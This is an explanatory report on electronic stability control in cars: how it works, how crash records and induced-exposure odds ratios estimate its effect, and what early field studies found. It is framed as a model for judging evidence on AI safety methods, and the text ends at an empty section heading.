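# Electronic stability control: measured crash reduction, adoption, and what comparable evidence for AI safety methods would require

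## What is electronic stability control, and why compare it with AI safety methods?

Electronic stability control (ESC) is a car system that compares where the driver is steering with how the car is turning, and brakes individual wheels or cuts engine power to correct the difference. Carmakers first sold it in 1995, and by 2014 both the United States and the European Union required it on new cars. During those years, researchers counted how many cars had ESC and used crash records to estimate how much less often those cars crashed.

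ESC is a useful comparison for AI safety methods because there are data on both its adoption and the risk it was meant to reduce, so researchers can check whether the two changed together and which changed first. When AI developers adopt a safety method, that alone doesn't show that risk has fallen. They may have adopted it because they thought it was worth having, or because customers or regulators pressed for it. The method may have no effect, and developers may also leave effective methods unused.

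In this report, an AI safety method is a training technique or safeguard meant to make an AI system less likely to cause harm, such as training a model to refuse requests for help with a weapon, or filtering its answers. Adoption means use in products that people have. For cars, it is measured by the installation rate (the share of new vehicles sold with ESC) and the fleet share (the share of all vehicles on the road that have it), which can reach the same level years apart. Field evidence is measurement of harmful outcomes in ordinary use, such as crash records. It does not include test-track results or an AI system's score on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of test problems.

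### Where ESC came from

*Statistical Analysis of the Effectiveness of Electronic Stability Control (ESC) Systems* (Dang, 2007), a report for the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), describes ESC as the third in a series of braking technologies, after antilock brakes (ABS) and traction control. ABS eases the brake pressure on a wheel that is about to lock in an emergency stop, so that the wheel keeps rolling. Traction control deals with driven wheels that lose their grip under acceleration. Both need wheel speed sensors and a way to change brake pressure independently of the driver. ESC uses the same hardware and adds sensors for the car's rotation and sideways motion.

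*Safety and Performance Enhancement*, by Bosch engineers Liebemann, Meder and colleagues, reports that the German supplier delivered its first ESC system in 1995, for the Mercedes-Benz S-Class. Toyota introduced a system in Japan the same year. American buyers could get ESC from 1997, at first mostly in luxury cars. Carmakers sell it under many names, including ESP, VSC and StabiliTrak, but the systems work in much the same way. ESC shares hardware with antilock brakes, but that doesn't guarantee the same safety record. Antilock brakes did well on test tracks and much less well in crash statistics.

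### How the system works

ESC measures wheel speed, steering angle, lateral acceleration (the sideways acceleration that pushes a passenger towards the door in a bend) and yaw rate, which is how fast the car turns about its vertical axis. NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Electronic Stability Control Systems; Controls and Displays*, the 2007 rule that made ESC compulsory on new light vehicles in the US, gives the example of a car following a large circle painted on a parking lot. If the car takes ten seconds to get halfway round, its heading has changed by 180 degrees, so its yaw rate is 18 degrees per second.

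The computer begins with the driver's intention. In the original Bosch design, van Zanten, Erhardt and Pfaff, in *VDC, The Vehicle Dynamics Control System of Bosch*, derived the desired motion from the steering angle, the position of the accelerator pedal and the brake pressure. For the yaw rate, the core of the calculation is a model of a car in a steady bend. In the notation of a Linköping University lecture, *Vehicle Dynamics and Control*, slightly simplified, the intended yaw rate Ω is

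Ω = V × δ / (L + K × V² / g)

where V is the speed, δ the angle of the front wheels, L the wheelbase (the distance between the axles), g the acceleration of gravity, and K the understeer gradient. K describes how much extra steering the car needs as the sideways acceleration grows.

For example, a car with a wheelbase of 2.7 metres and a K of 0.04 radians per g (about 2.3 degrees) is travelling at 25 metres per second (90 km/h) when the driver turns the front wheels by 1.5 degrees. The denominator is 2.7 + 2.55 = 5.25 metres. The intended yaw rate is therefore 25 × 1.5 / 5.25, or about 7.1 degrees per second, which at this speed corresponds to a bend with a radius of 200 metres.

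Carmakers design every light vehicle with a positive K, because such a car straightens out by itself once the driver centres the wheel. If K is negative, the denominator shrinks as speed rises and reaches zero at a critical speed, above which a small bump or gust is enough to start a spin. For a K of −0.04 and the same wheelbase, the critical speed is about 93 km/h. This can happen in an emergency even to a car that is safe in everyday driving, because the effective K turns negative if the rear tyres run out of grip before the front ones.

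For the comparison, the yaw rate sensor measures the car's actual rotation. Speed and lateral acceleration provide a second check. The speed squared divided by the lateral acceleration gives the radius of the path, and the speed divided by that radius gives the corresponding yaw rate. In the example, a lateral acceleration of 3.1 metres per second squared gives a radius of 200 metres and a yaw rate of 7.1 degrees per second. All the values agree, so ESC stays inactive, as it does through nearly all ordinary driving. It intervenes only when the gap exceeds a threshold chosen by the manufacturer.

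Now suppose the yaw rate sensor reads 12 degrees per second while speed and lateral acceleration stay the same. The car is rotating about 5 degrees per second faster than its path bends, so it has begun to travel partly sideways. The sideslip angle is the angle between where a car points and where it is going. According to Liebemann and colleagues, steering loses its effect at a sideslip angle of about 12 degrees on dry asphalt and about 2 degrees on polished ice. If the angle grows by 5 degrees per second, the driver has roughly two and a half seconds before that happens on asphalt and less than half a second on ice.

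On a slippery road, a car can rotate at exactly the intended rate and still slide wide of the intended path, so ESC has to limit sideslip as well as yaw rate. Van Zanten (2000) called the slip angle a crucial indicator of whether a car can still manoeuvre. The sensors do not measure this angle directly, so the software has to estimate it.

The system corrects a skid by braking one wheel, which twists the car about its vertical axis. The choice of wheel depends on the kind of skid. Both cases below are in left-hand bends.

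- **Oversteer.** The rear slides outwards and the car turns too fast, towards a spin. ESC brakes the right front wheel, on the outside of the bend. The drag on the right side turns the nose back to the right. The braked tyre also loses some of its sideways grip, which had been pulling the nose into the bend, so both effects work in the same direction.
- **Understeer.** The front slides outwards and the car turns too slowly, ploughing straight on. ESC brakes the left rear wheel, on the inside. The drag on the left side turns the nose into the bend, and the weaker sideways grip at the rear lets the car rotate further.

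In both cases ESC can also cut engine power and apply other brakes to slow the car. A double lane change may require both corrections within a few seconds. Too much understeer correction can make the car spin. ESC manufacturers generally omit understeer correction on high-grip surfaces for vehicles tall enough to tip over on flat pavement.

A good driver can do only part of what electronic stability control does. On dry pavement, a car responds in proportion to the steering wheel up to a lateral acceleration of about 0.5 g, and average drivers have all their experience in that range. Beyond it, the response changes and can lag. An expert may stop a spin by countersteering, but NHTSA considered an average driver in a panic unlikely to try. Near the limit of the tires' grip, even an expert's steering has little effect, but braking a single wheel still turns the car.

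A University of Iowa experiment, which NHTSA described in the rule, tested this with 120 ordinary drivers in a motion simulator, half of them with ESC switched on. They met three emergencies: a car backing into their lane followed by an oncoming one, a bend that tightened without warning, and a sudden side wind. Drivers lost control in 50 of 179 runs without ESC and 6 of 179 with it, a reduction of 88 percent. This is strong simulator evidence that the mechanism works for people with no special skill. But because the experimenters built an emergency into every run, the result doesn't show how often drivers meet one on real roads, or whether they drive faster once they know the car has ESC.

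### What it cannot do

ESC does not increase the tyres' grip. The tightest bend a car can hold has a radius of V² / (μ × g), where V is the car's speed, μ is the coefficient of friction between tyre and road, and g is the acceleration due to gravity. At 90 km/h that radius is about 71 metres on a dry surface with a μ of 0.9, and about 212 metres on a wet, slick one with a μ of 0.3. The car therefore cannot follow the 200-metre bend in the example on the slick surface, whichever wheel ESC brakes. It will run wide and perhaps leave the road, though ESC should keep it from spinning.

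The system also does not help when a car leaves the road while going where it is steered. If a driver dozes off and the car drifts onto the verge, the yaw rate matches the steering angle, so the system has nothing to correct. Liebemann and colleagues, whose employer sold the system, wrote that it could not prevent all accidents or make up for every driver error.

### Which crashes should fall

ESC's mechanism is so specific that we can predict which crashes it should prevent, but a few terms need defining first. A run-off-road crash is a single-vehicle crash in which the vehicle leaves the road and hits something or rolls over. In a first-event rollover, the first harmful event is the vehicle rolling over. US statistics separate passenger cars from light trucks and vans (LTVs), a class that includes SUVs, pickups and minivans.

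- **Run-off-road crashes should fall**, since many begin with a skid. They should not disappear, because some begin with a sleeping or distracted driver, or with far too much speed.
- **Rollovers should fall at least as much.** This is less obvious, since braking one wheel does little to stop a vehicle from tipping once it has hit a kerb. But in US data for 2000–2004, single-vehicle crashes made up 82 percent of the rollovers that ended with a tow truck, and 88 percent of those happened after the vehicle had left the roadway. Together that is about 72 percent of the total. An older NHTSA audit found that in about 95 percent of single-vehicle rollovers something had tripped the vehicle, such as a kerb or soft soil. ESC keeps vehicles away from such obstacles, and one that does leave the road is less likely to be travelling sideways. LTVs have the most to gain, because their high centre of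 gravity makes a sideways slide more dangerous.
- **The effect should be largest on slippery roads**, where loss of control starts at lower speeds and leaves the driver less time, although the low grip also limits what ESC can do.
- **Crashes between vehicles should fall only a little.** ESC can stop a car from sliding into the oncoming lane, but many collisions at junctions involve no skid at all.

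It is unclear from how ESC works whether it would reduce collisions with pedestrians, cyclists and animals. ESC may help a driver swerve around them, but many of these collisions happen before the driver swerves.

Crashes that ESC should not affect are just as useful. Dang listed those in which the vehicle was stopped, parked, reversing, or entering or leaving a parking space, was moving at less than 10 miles per hour, was struck from behind, or was not at fault in a collision with another vehicle on a dry road. Researchers use such crashes as a control group and compare them with a response group, the crashes that ESC could prevent. Dang drew up her list after the first field studies had reported large reductions, so it was not a blind forecast, but the reasoning behind it relies only on the design that Bosch's engineers published in 1995. ESC cannot prevent another driver from hitting a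 car from behind at a red light. If cars with ESC had also had fewer of those crashes, by a similar margin, the reductions would more likely have been due to something else about the cars or the people who bought them.

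## How can crash records show the effect of a device that prevents crashes?

When ESC stops a skid before it causes a crash, nobody writes a report, so crash records contain only the crashes that ESC failed to prevent. To estimate how many it did prevent, researchers have to work out how many crashes the same cars would have had without it and compare that with the actual number.

Crash counts alone cannot show whether ESC prevents crashes. Cars with ESC might have half as many crashes as cars without it because there are half as many of them on the road, or because their owners drive half as far. In the early 2000s, American researchers had no large-scale mileage data for individual cars. They also did not know directly which of the crashed cars had ESC, because the law did not yet require it and police reports had no separate field for it.

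### Which cars had ESC?

Most crash files contain the vehicle identification number (VIN), a code unique to each vehicle that identifies its make, model and model year. Dang matched VINs to published equipment lists and checked with the manufacturers when the lists disagreed. She included only models that went from having no ESC to having it on every car. The Lexus LS400, for instance, had no ESC in model years 1997–1998 and had it as standard in 1999–2000, so analysts can tell from a crashed LS400's model year whether it had ESC.

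Dang excluded the model years in which ESC was an option, because the VIN is the same whether or not the buyer paid for it. The Chevrolet Corvette, for example, had no ESC in 1997, offered it as an option from 1998 to 2000 and had it as standard from 2001, so she excluded the three middle years. Including optional years would have put some cars in the wrong group, which usually makes a device look less effective than it is. When she added the optional-ESC cars and counted them all as unequipped, the overall estimate changed little.

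Dropping these cars also helps because people who pay extra for a safety option may be more careful drivers than people who decline it. Once ESC is standard, every buyer of the model gets it.

The cars with ESC are always newer than the ones they are compared with, so differences in their crash rates may partly reflect other changes the manufacturer made. Dang left out the 2003–2004 Toyota 4Runner because Toyota had redesigned it to be harder to tip over, and its lower rollover rate would have counted in favour of ESC. In a later evaluation, NHTSA used at most the last three model years before each model switched to ESC and the first three after, to keep the two versions as alike as possible.

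Missing VINs also made much of the data unusable. NHTSA held crash files from 28 states, and Dang could use seven. Ten of the others recorded no VINs, and most of the rest were missing too many or ended too early. California had no VINs either, but it was too large to leave out, so she used only its Mercedes-Benz vehicles, for which the make and model year were a fair guide to the equipment. The national census of fatal crashes, the Fatality Analysis Reporting System (FARS), was much more complete, with VINs for at least 97 percent of vehicles.

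In *Is ESP Effective on French Roads?* (ESP is another name for ESC), Page and Cuny had to identify cars by a code that police officers copied from the registration document, and errors made half of the codes unusable. They ended up studying a single model, the Renault Laguna, whose second version had ESC as standard from January 2001. That version also had emergency brake assist, which the old one lacked, and better occupant protection.

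Carmakers have since removed much of this difficulty by sharing their build records. For a 2019 study by the University of Michigan Transportation Research Institute (UMTRI), General Motors provided lists of the safety equipment on more than 3.7 million vehicles. Such lists allow researchers to include optional equipment as well.

### How control crashes replace mileage

To get round the missing mileage, researchers use the control crashes, which ESC should not affect, as a measure of how much people drove each group of cars. Suppose one group has twice as many cases as another in which somebody else hits the car from behind. It has probably been on the road about twice as much. This is induced exposure, and it needs only four counts:

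| | Cars without ESC | Cars with ESC |
|---|---|---|
| Control crashes | a | b |
| Response crashes | c | d |

Let M₀ be the total miles that people drove in the cars without ESC, and M₁ the total for the cars with it. Let k₀ and k₁ be the number of control crashes per mile in the two groups, and r₀ and r₁ the number of response crashes per mile. Then

a = M₀ × k₀  b = M₁ × k₁  c = M₀ × r₀  d = M₁ × r₁

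The change in response crashes, divided by the change in control crashes, is the odds ratio:

(d / c) / (b / a) = (M₁r₁ / M₀r₀) / (M₁k₁ / M₀k₀) = (r₁ / r₀) / (k₁ / k₀)

The miles cancel. What remains is one relative risk divided by another, which is how Page and Cuny write it. We want r₁/r₀, the risk of a response crash with ESC relative to the risk without it. We can't observe k₁/k₀, but if ESC has no effect on control crashes and the two groups are otherwise alike, it equals 1 and drops out. So

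effectiveness = 1 − (d / c) / (b / a)

The comparison requires that, without ESC, the ratio of response crashes to control crashes would have been the same in both groups, and that ESC changes only the response crashes. The groups can differ in other ways. If the owners of ESC cars are 10 percent less likely to have any kind of crash, b and d both fall by 10 percent and the odds ratio stays the same. Unreported crashes also don't change it, as long as the reporting rate for each type of crash is the same in both groups.

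A difference that affects one type of crash more than the other does not cancel out. Owners who rarely drive on country roads at night will have few run-off-road crashes compared with the number of times they are hit from behind. If these owners are more likely than others to have ESC, the analyst will credit ESC with preventing crashes that their driving habits prevented.

NHTSA had already used this design to evaluate antilock brakes before it evaluated ESC. *An Analysis of the Crash Experience of Passenger Cars* (1995) relies on the same assumption, that the device does not affect the non-relevant crashes.

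### A worked example

Dang's counts for passenger cars in fatal crashes from 1997 to 2004, with run-off-road crashes as the response group, were:

| | Cars without ESC | Cars with ESC |
|---|---|---|
| Control crashes | 166 | 183 |
| Run-off-road crashes | 217 | 154 |

The cars with ESC had 183/166, or 1.10 times, as many control crashes as the cars without it. If ESC had no effect, they should also have had 1.10 times as many run-off-road crashes, which is about 239. They had 154, so ESC prevented an estimated 85 or so fatal crashes in this group of cars. The odds ratio is 154/239, or 0.644, and the effectiveness is 1 − 0.644, or 36 percent.

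With only a few hundred crashes, some of this could be luck. Dang treated the four counts as independent Poisson variables, the usual model for the number of rare events in a given period. She then worked with the natural logarithm of the odds ratio, because chance errors in the ratio itself are lopsided (it can't fall below zero but has no upper limit) and the logarithm makes them roughly symmetrical. The standard error of the logarithm is

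√(1/a + 1/b + 1/c + 1/d) = √(1/166 + 1/183 + 1/217 + 1/154) = 0.150

The logarithm of 0.644 is −0.440. A 90 percent interval extends 1.645 standard errors to either side, from −0.688 to −0.193. Converting these limits back gives odds ratios of 0.503 to 0.824, or an effectiveness between 18 and 50 percent. Chance is unlikely to explain the whole reduction, but the data are consistent with either a modest benefit or a very large one. A 95 percent interval, which is more common in research, would run from about 14 to 52 percent.

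Dang chose 90 percent because NHTSA customarily uses a more lenient one-sided test when it expects safety equipment to help or, at worst, do nothing. That assumption is generous for an unproven device, but it makes no difference here because the result also easily passes the stricter two-sided test.

In this formula, each count adds its reciprocal to the sum, so one small count can make the estimate imprecise however large the other three are. To halve the standard error, researchers need four times as many crashes in every cell. The need for large counts is one reason to study police-reported crashes as well as fatal ones, although each state codes its crashes differently. Dang calculated a separate odds ratio for each state and averaged the logarithms, giving more weight to states with more data. For run-off-road crashes in passenger cars, Florida had a weight of 171 and Kentucky 27. She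 based the interval on how much the states' results differed, so less consistent results would make it wider.

The 36 percent reduction applies to all fatal run-off-road crashes, including those that involved no skid. Those crashes dilute the estimate without invalidating it, so the reduction in crashes that began with a skid is presumably larger. The reduction in crashes of all kinds is smaller. In an example from Dang, a 30 percent reduction in the relevant crashes is a 15 percent reduction overall if half of all crashes are relevant.

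### What if ESC changes the control crashes too?

If ESC prevents a share e of response crashes but also a share s of control crashes, the count b is too low and the odds ratio is (1 − e) / (1 − s) instead of 1 − e. The larger ratio makes the estimated effectiveness too low. If ESC had prevented 10 percent of the control crashes in the worked example, the true relative risk would be 0.644 × 0.9, or 0.58, and the true effectiveness would be 42 percent instead of 36 percent.

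Dang's first study, in 2004, probably had this problem, because its control group included all multi-vehicle crashes, and ESC may prevent some of those. For the 2007 report she used her narrower list of control crashes. Stationary and very slow vehicles alone would have made the cleanest control group, but too few of them were in fatal crashes, so she added the other types on the list. She left out the not-at-fault vehicles on wet roads because police judgments of fault are not always reliable and a skid may have contributed to the crash.

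The method can also overestimate effectiveness. If drivers feel safer with ESC and drive faster, they may have more control crashes, which makes b too high. With 10 percent more control crashes in the worked example, the true relative risk would be 0.71 and the true effectiveness only 29 percent. Page and Cuny acknowledged that their method assumes drivers do not adapt in this way, but cited a Swedish finding that cars with ESC were the striking car in about the usual proportion of rear-end collisions. That is some evidence against adaptation in the first years, but habits could change more slowly. *Meta-analysis of the safety effect of electronic stability control* (af Wåhlberg and Dorn, 2024) lists induced exposure itself and long-term driver adaptation among the things that might have inflated the published estimates.

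Researchers have used real mileage to check the induced-exposure method for a newer device, automatic emergency braking, which brakes by itself when a collision is imminent. The method would overstate the device's benefit if vehicles that have it were hit from behind more often, which one might expect because sudden braking can surprise the driver behind. MITRE, which runs a data-sharing partnership between NHTSA and carmakers, tested for this in *Advanced Driver Assistance System Crash Rate Assessment Using Vehicle-Specific Mileage Data* (2025). Nine manufacturers supplied odometer readings for 8.6 million vehicles, from dealer visits or directly from the cars. The analysts matched the vehicles to police reports, found nearly 280,000 of them in crashes, and compared how often those with and without automatic emergency braking were hit from behind per mile.

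The rates were lower with automatic braking, or about the same. MITRE took this as support for induced exposure, and it is evidence against the worry that the method overstates the benefit of automatic braking. But the test covered two models from each manufacturer, all from model years 2018 to 2023, and it examined automatic braking rather than ESC. The result makes the method more credible in general but does not show that ESC had no effect on the control crashes in the ESC studies.

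### Crashes per registered vehicle

Studies can also avoid the problem by not using control crashes. Charles Farmer, a statistician at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded US research body, divided the number of crashes by the number of registered vehicles. His 2004 study compared models that had ESC as standard with earlier versions of the same models. According to IIHS's *Electronic Stability Control Effectively Reduces Single-Vehicle Crash Risk* (2004), the earlier versions were physically identical except for ESC. Some had offered ESC as an option, but very few buyers chose it.

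USDOT's *Electronic Stability Control (ESC) systems can reduce the risk of fatal crashes* (2013), a summary of later IIHS research, describes the calculation. For each model, the analysts multiplied the crash rate of the version without ESC by the number of registrations of the version with ESC to get the number of crashes expected if ESC had no effect. They then divided the total actual crashes for all models by the total expected crashes.

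Suppose a vehicle model without ESC had 20 fatal crashes in 200,000 registered vehicle years, where one vehicle year is one vehicle registered for one year. That is one fatal crash per 10,000 vehicle years. At that rate, the version with ESC would have 30 fatal crashes in 300,000 vehicle years. If it had 21, the risk ratio would be 21/30, or 0.70, and the estimated reduction would be 30 percent.

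This design compares each model with itself, which controls for differences between models such as a Corvette and a family saloon. Researchers also don't have to assume which crashes ESC can affect, so they can estimate its effect on multi-vehicle crashes directly. IIHS criticised some earlier studies for assuming that ESC would not affect these crashes. If drivers with ESC take more risks, the result includes any extra crashes this causes.

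The design does not account for how far people drove or how cautious they were. A registered car may cover 5,000 miles a year or 25,000. If owners drove the versions with ESC 10 percent less, the crash rate would be roughly 10 percent lower even if ESC did nothing, whereas induced exposure would cancel that difference. More cautious owners would lower the rate for every type of crash, which would also look like an effect of ESC. Farmer adjusted for the age of the vehicles, but registration counts contain no information about how the owners drive.

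Even counting crashes per mile would not fully solve this. MITRE cites a 2023 review by Elvik which suggests that crashes do not rise in proportion to annual mileage, so a group of cars driven half as far each year may not have half as many crashes. Mileage also doesn't distinguish a mile on an icy country road from a mile in slow city traffic.

The IIHS design and induced exposure therefore have different weaknesses. If both show similar reductions, neither a difference in mileage nor a badly chosen control group can be the whole explanation. Agreement does less to rule out anything that would bias both, such as a change in the owners that affected only run-off-road crashes.

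### Logistic regression

Logistic regression can deal with some differences of that kind, provided that the crash records contain them. Dang used it to check her simple tables. She took the same two types of fatal crash, run-off-road and control, and modelled the probability p that a given crash was a run-off-road crash. In outline, the equation is

ln(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + β₁ × ESC + β₂ × male + β₃ × young + β₄ × night + β₅ × rural + β₆ × freeway + a term for the group of models

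Each named variable is 1 if the description fits and 0 if it does not, and "young" means a driver aged 16 to 24. The regression finds the coefficients that fit the data best. With ESC as the only variable, e^β₁ would be exactly the odds ratio from the four counts. With the other variables included, it is the odds ratio for crashes that are alike in those respects, such as crashes of young men on rural roads at night with and without ESC. The equation assumes that ESC changes the odds by the same factor in all these situations, which may not be true.

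Dang's regression for passenger cars used 708 cases and gave a β₁ of −0.784. Since e^−0.784 is 0.46, the adjusted reduction was 54 percent, compared with 36 percent from the simple table. She concluded that the simple method was not biased in favour of ESC. That conclusion is fair for the variables in the model, but the size of the change is a concern. The two analyses used almost the same number of crashes, yet 54 percent lies outside the simple estimate's interval of 18 to 50 percent. That interval accounts only for chance, not for uncertainty about which adjustments to make. The adjustment made little difference for LTVs, where the regression gave 68 percent and the table gave 70 percent.

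Dang's regression still uses control crashes, so it also assumes that ESC does not affect them. It cannot adjust for unrecorded factors such as driver caution. Dang left vehicle age out of the final model because its effect was not statistically significant, but with so few cases, that doesn't show that age made no difference. Later researchers have usually had more variables to work with. *Effectiveness of electronic stability control on single-vehicle accidents* (2015), a Danish study, reports a crude and an adjusted odds ratio from eight years of injury crashes, so readers can see how much the adjustment changes the result.

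Regression cannot adjust for differences between cars that always come together with ESC. Page and Cuny first tried to include several car models and adjust for the model. But in their data, the cars of a given model either all had ESC or all lacked it, so the effect of the model could not be distinguished from the effect of ESC. They kept only the Laguna, but Renault had introduced emergency brake assist on it together with ESC. Since no adjustment could separate the effects of the two systems, they removed from the control group every type of crash in which harder braking might have helped.

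## What did the first field studies find?

Until 2003, too few cars had ESC for researchers to measure its effect by counting crashes, so they could only estimate it by asking experts. In 2001, Sferco, Page and colleagues asked crash reconstruction specialists to review records of European crashes and judge whether ESC would have made a difference. The specialists thought it would have influenced 18 percent of the injury crashes and 34 percent of the fatal ones. Scully and Newstead point out in *Preliminary Evaluation of Electronic Stability Control Effectiveness in Australasia* (2007) that the specialists rarely said ESC would definitely have prevented a particular crash.

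### Japan and Sweden

Aga and Okada published the first crash count, for three Toyota models in Japan. According to Dang's summary, the versions with ESC had 36 percent fewer single-vehicle crashes per 10,000 vehicles per year and 28 percent fewer head-on collisions than the versions without it. For severe crashes, the reductions were about 50 and 40 percent, respectively. Aga and Okada had no control crashes to correct for differences in how people drove the two versions. Toyota sold the cars and, according to Safety Research & Strategies (2004), presented the follow-up study itself.

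In that follow-up, *Characteristics of Vehicle Stability Control's Effectiveness*, Aga and Okada (2004) sorted crashes by the driver's mistake. ESC somewhat reduced crashes in which drivers had mishandled the car or misjudged the situation, but had little effect on those in which they had failed to notice something. This fits how ESC works, since it can only correct a skid.

*The effectiveness of ESP (Electronic Stability Program) in reducing real life accidents* (Lie, Tingvall and colleagues, 2004), a Swedish study, applied the induced exposure method to police-reported injury crashes from 2000 to 2002, with rear-end crashes on dry roads as the control group. Cars with ESC had 22 percent fewer crashes of all other kinds. The reduction was greater on slippery roads, at 32 percent on wet roads and 38 percent on ice and snow.

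The same team repeated the study in 2006 with crashes from 1998 to 2004. The overall reduction was 17 percent for injury crashes and 22 percent for serious and fatal ones. For serious and fatal crashes that involved a loss of control, it was 56 percent on wet roads and 49 percent on ice and snow. These last two figures cover only the crashes that ESC is meant to prevent, so they can't be compared with the 32 and 38 percent from the 2004 study.

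### The first American estimates

In September 2004, NHTSA published a preliminary note by Dang (2004), who compared single-vehicle crashes in five states with multi-vehicle crashes as the control group. She excluded collisions with pedestrians, cyclists and animals. Cars without ESC had 1,483 single-vehicle and 19,444 multi-vehicle crashes, and cars with it had 699 and 14,090. Relative to the control group, single-vehicle crashes fell by 35 percent for cars (95 percent interval 29 to 41) and 67 percent for SUVs (60 to 74). For fatal crashes nationwide, she estimated reductions of 30 percent for cars (10 to 50) and 63 percent for SUVs (44 to 81). The last estimate was based on only 25 fatal single-vehicle crashes of SUVs with ESC.

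Multi-vehicle crashes were so much more common that even a small increase in them could have cancelled the benefit, so Dang also compared crashes per 100,000 registered vehicle years. She found that multi-vehicle crashes had fallen slightly too. Her main worry was that a few manufacturers dominated the sample. Mercedes-Benz and BMW made 61 percent of the cars, and Toyota and its luxury brand Lexus made 78 percent of the SUVs. In single-vehicle crashes, occupants of the SUVs with ESC also wore seat belts more often (58 percent against 49 percent), which may have exaggerated the reduction in deaths. NHTSA expected to wait at least another year or two for a more representative set of vehicles.

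Farmer's IIHS study, published the same year, measured crashes per registered vehicle. In seven states over two years, single-vehicle crashes fell by 41 percent (33 to 48). Fatal single-vehicle crashes nationwide fell by 56 percent (39 to 68). The sample included more makes, among them Audi, Volkswagen, Volvo, Jaguar and Acura, but IIHS still had too little data to tell whether some versions of ESC worked better than others. Farmer conceded that the sample also leaned towards high-performance vehicles.

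Farmer's earlier analysis had combined cars and SUVs, but by 2006 he had 50 percent more data and could separate them. Single-vehicle crashes were down 33 percent for cars and 49 percent for SUVs, and fatal single-vehicle crashes were down 53 percent for cars and 59 percent for SUVs. He also found that ESC reduced fatal multi-vehicle crashes by 25 percent for cars and 32 to 37 percent for SUVs.

That last finding helps explain why Farmer's figure for fatal car crashes, 53 percent, is higher than Dang's 30 percent. If ESC prevents a quarter of the crashes in the control group, Dang's method would measure a true reduction of 53 percent as 37 percent (1 − 0.47/0.75), which is well within her interval. But the same correction makes the results for SUVs disagree. Farmer's figures imply that Dang should have found a reduction of 35 to 40 percent, and she found 63 percent. Both studies found a large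 reduction in fatal crashes for cars and SUVs, but they differ on how much larger it is for SUVs.

### The Michigan study

In 2006, Paul Green and John Woodrooffe of UMTRI added another American estimate. According to The Safety Record's *New Study Confirms Effectiveness of ESC* (2006), they used crashes from 1995 to 2003 in FARS and in the General Estimates System, a national sample of police-reported crashes. ESC reduced fatal single-vehicle crashes by 31 percent in cars and 50 percent in SUVs. In the police-reported sample, it reduced run-off-road crashes by 55 percent in cars and 70 percent in SUVs, with vehicles hit from behind as the control group. The reductions remained significant when Green and Woodrooffe repeated the analysis with vehicles no more than three years old to check whether the age of the unequipped vehicles explained the result.

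The university's announcement, *Electronic stability control is a lifesaver in rollovers* (2006), led with a 73 percent reduction in the odds of a fatal rollover for SUVs and a 40 percent reduction for cars. The figure for cars is well below the 70 percent that Dang found a year later. Scully and Newstead list the Michigan rollover results as applying to dry roads, where ESC should help least, which may explain part of the gap.

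### The 2007 NHTSA report

Dang's full report covered fatal crashes to 2004 and police-reported crashes in seven states to 2003. It broke the crashes down more finely than any of the earlier studies. The table gives her estimated percentage reductions, and a minus sign means an increase.

| Type of crash | Fatal, cars | Fatal, LTVs | Police-reported, cars | Police-reported, LTVs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
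| First-event rollover | 70 | 88 | 64 | 85 |
| All run-off-road | 36 | 70 | 45 | 72 |
| At fault in a multi-vehicle crash | 19* | 34 | 13 | 16 |
| Pedestrian, cyclist or animal | −36* | −6* | 26 | −11* |
| All crashes | 14* | 28 | 8 | 10 |

\* Not statistically significant.

As the mechanism predicts, the reductions are largest for rollovers, smaller for run-off-road crashes as a whole and smaller still for collisions with other vehicles. They are larger for LTVs than for cars in every row except the one for pedestrians, cyclists and animals. Nearly all the LTVs in the sample were SUVs, because manufacturers had not yet put ESC on pickups or minivans.

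The results for crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and animals are too erratic to interpret, and Dang drew no conclusion from them. For cars, fatal crashes of this kind appeared to rise by 36 percent, with an interval from a 5 percent reduction to a 95 percent increase. Police-reported crashes of all severities appeared to fall by 26 percent.

The estimate of 88 percent for fatal rollovers of LTVs came from these counts:

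| | LTVs without ESC | LTVs with ESC |
|---|---|---|
| Control crashes | 153 | 95 |
| Fatal rollovers | 106 | 8 |

The LTVs with ESC had 0.62 times as many control crashes as those without it (95/153). If ESC had made no difference, they would have been expected to have about 66 fatal rollovers, but they had 8. Chance can't plausibly explain such a large difference, but the exact percentage reduction is uncertain because more than four-fifths of the statistical variance comes from the single count of 8. With 16 rollovers instead of 8, the estimated reduction would have been 76 percent. Dang's 90 percent interval runs from 77 to 94 percent.

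The state files are a useful check because most of the crashes in them were not fatal. LTV rollovers fell in all seven states, by 78 to 100 percent. Missouri had 31 rollovers without ESC and none with it. An odds ratio of zero has no logarithm, so Dang had to combine Missouri with Illinois to calculate an average. The results for cars varied more. Run-off-road crashes fell by 28 percent in Florida and by 66 percent in California, where the sample contained only Mercedes-Benz vehicles.

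Dang also compared two-channel ESC systems, which can brake only the front wheels, with four-channel systems, which can brake any wheel. Most of the General Motors cars had two-channel systems, while the other makes had four-channel systems. The four-channel systems reduced police-reported run-off-road crashes by more, and the difference was statistically significant. This is what one would expect if the braking itself prevents the crashes, but the comparison is also one between General Motors and other makes. The two-channel systems showed a larger reduction in fatal crashes, but with so few cases the difference could have been chance.

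### Why a large effect on some crashes is a modest effect on all of them

ESC reduced fatal rollovers of LTVs by 88 percent and all their fatal crashes by 28 percent. In the data behind both figures, LTVs without ESC had 583 fatal crashes, of which only 106 (18 percent) were first-event rollovers. Based on the control crashes, LTVs with ESC would have had about 362 fatal crashes if ESC had no effect. They had 261, which is 101 (28 percent) fewer. About 58 of those 101 were rollovers, and about 25 were other run-off-road crashes. Most of the rest were collisions in which the LTV was at fault.

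ESC reduces the total number of police-reported crashes by even less, because the crashes it can prevent make up a smaller share of them. Among cars without ESC, run-off-road crashes made up 32 percent of fatal crashes but less than 5 percent of crashes reported to police in Florida, so preventing all of them would have cut the Florida total by less than 5 percent. Most police-reported crashes are collisions in traffic that involve no skidding and few serious injuries.

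Farmer's results show the same difference. The 41 percent reduction he found in single-vehicle crashes amounted to 7 percent of all police-reported crashes, while the 56 percent reduction in fatal single-vehicle crashes amounted to 34 percent of all fatal crashes. The percentage for relevant crashes is the better test of whether ESC works as designed, but knowing how many crashes or deaths it prevents requires the percentage for all crashes or all fatal ones.

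### Europe and Australasia

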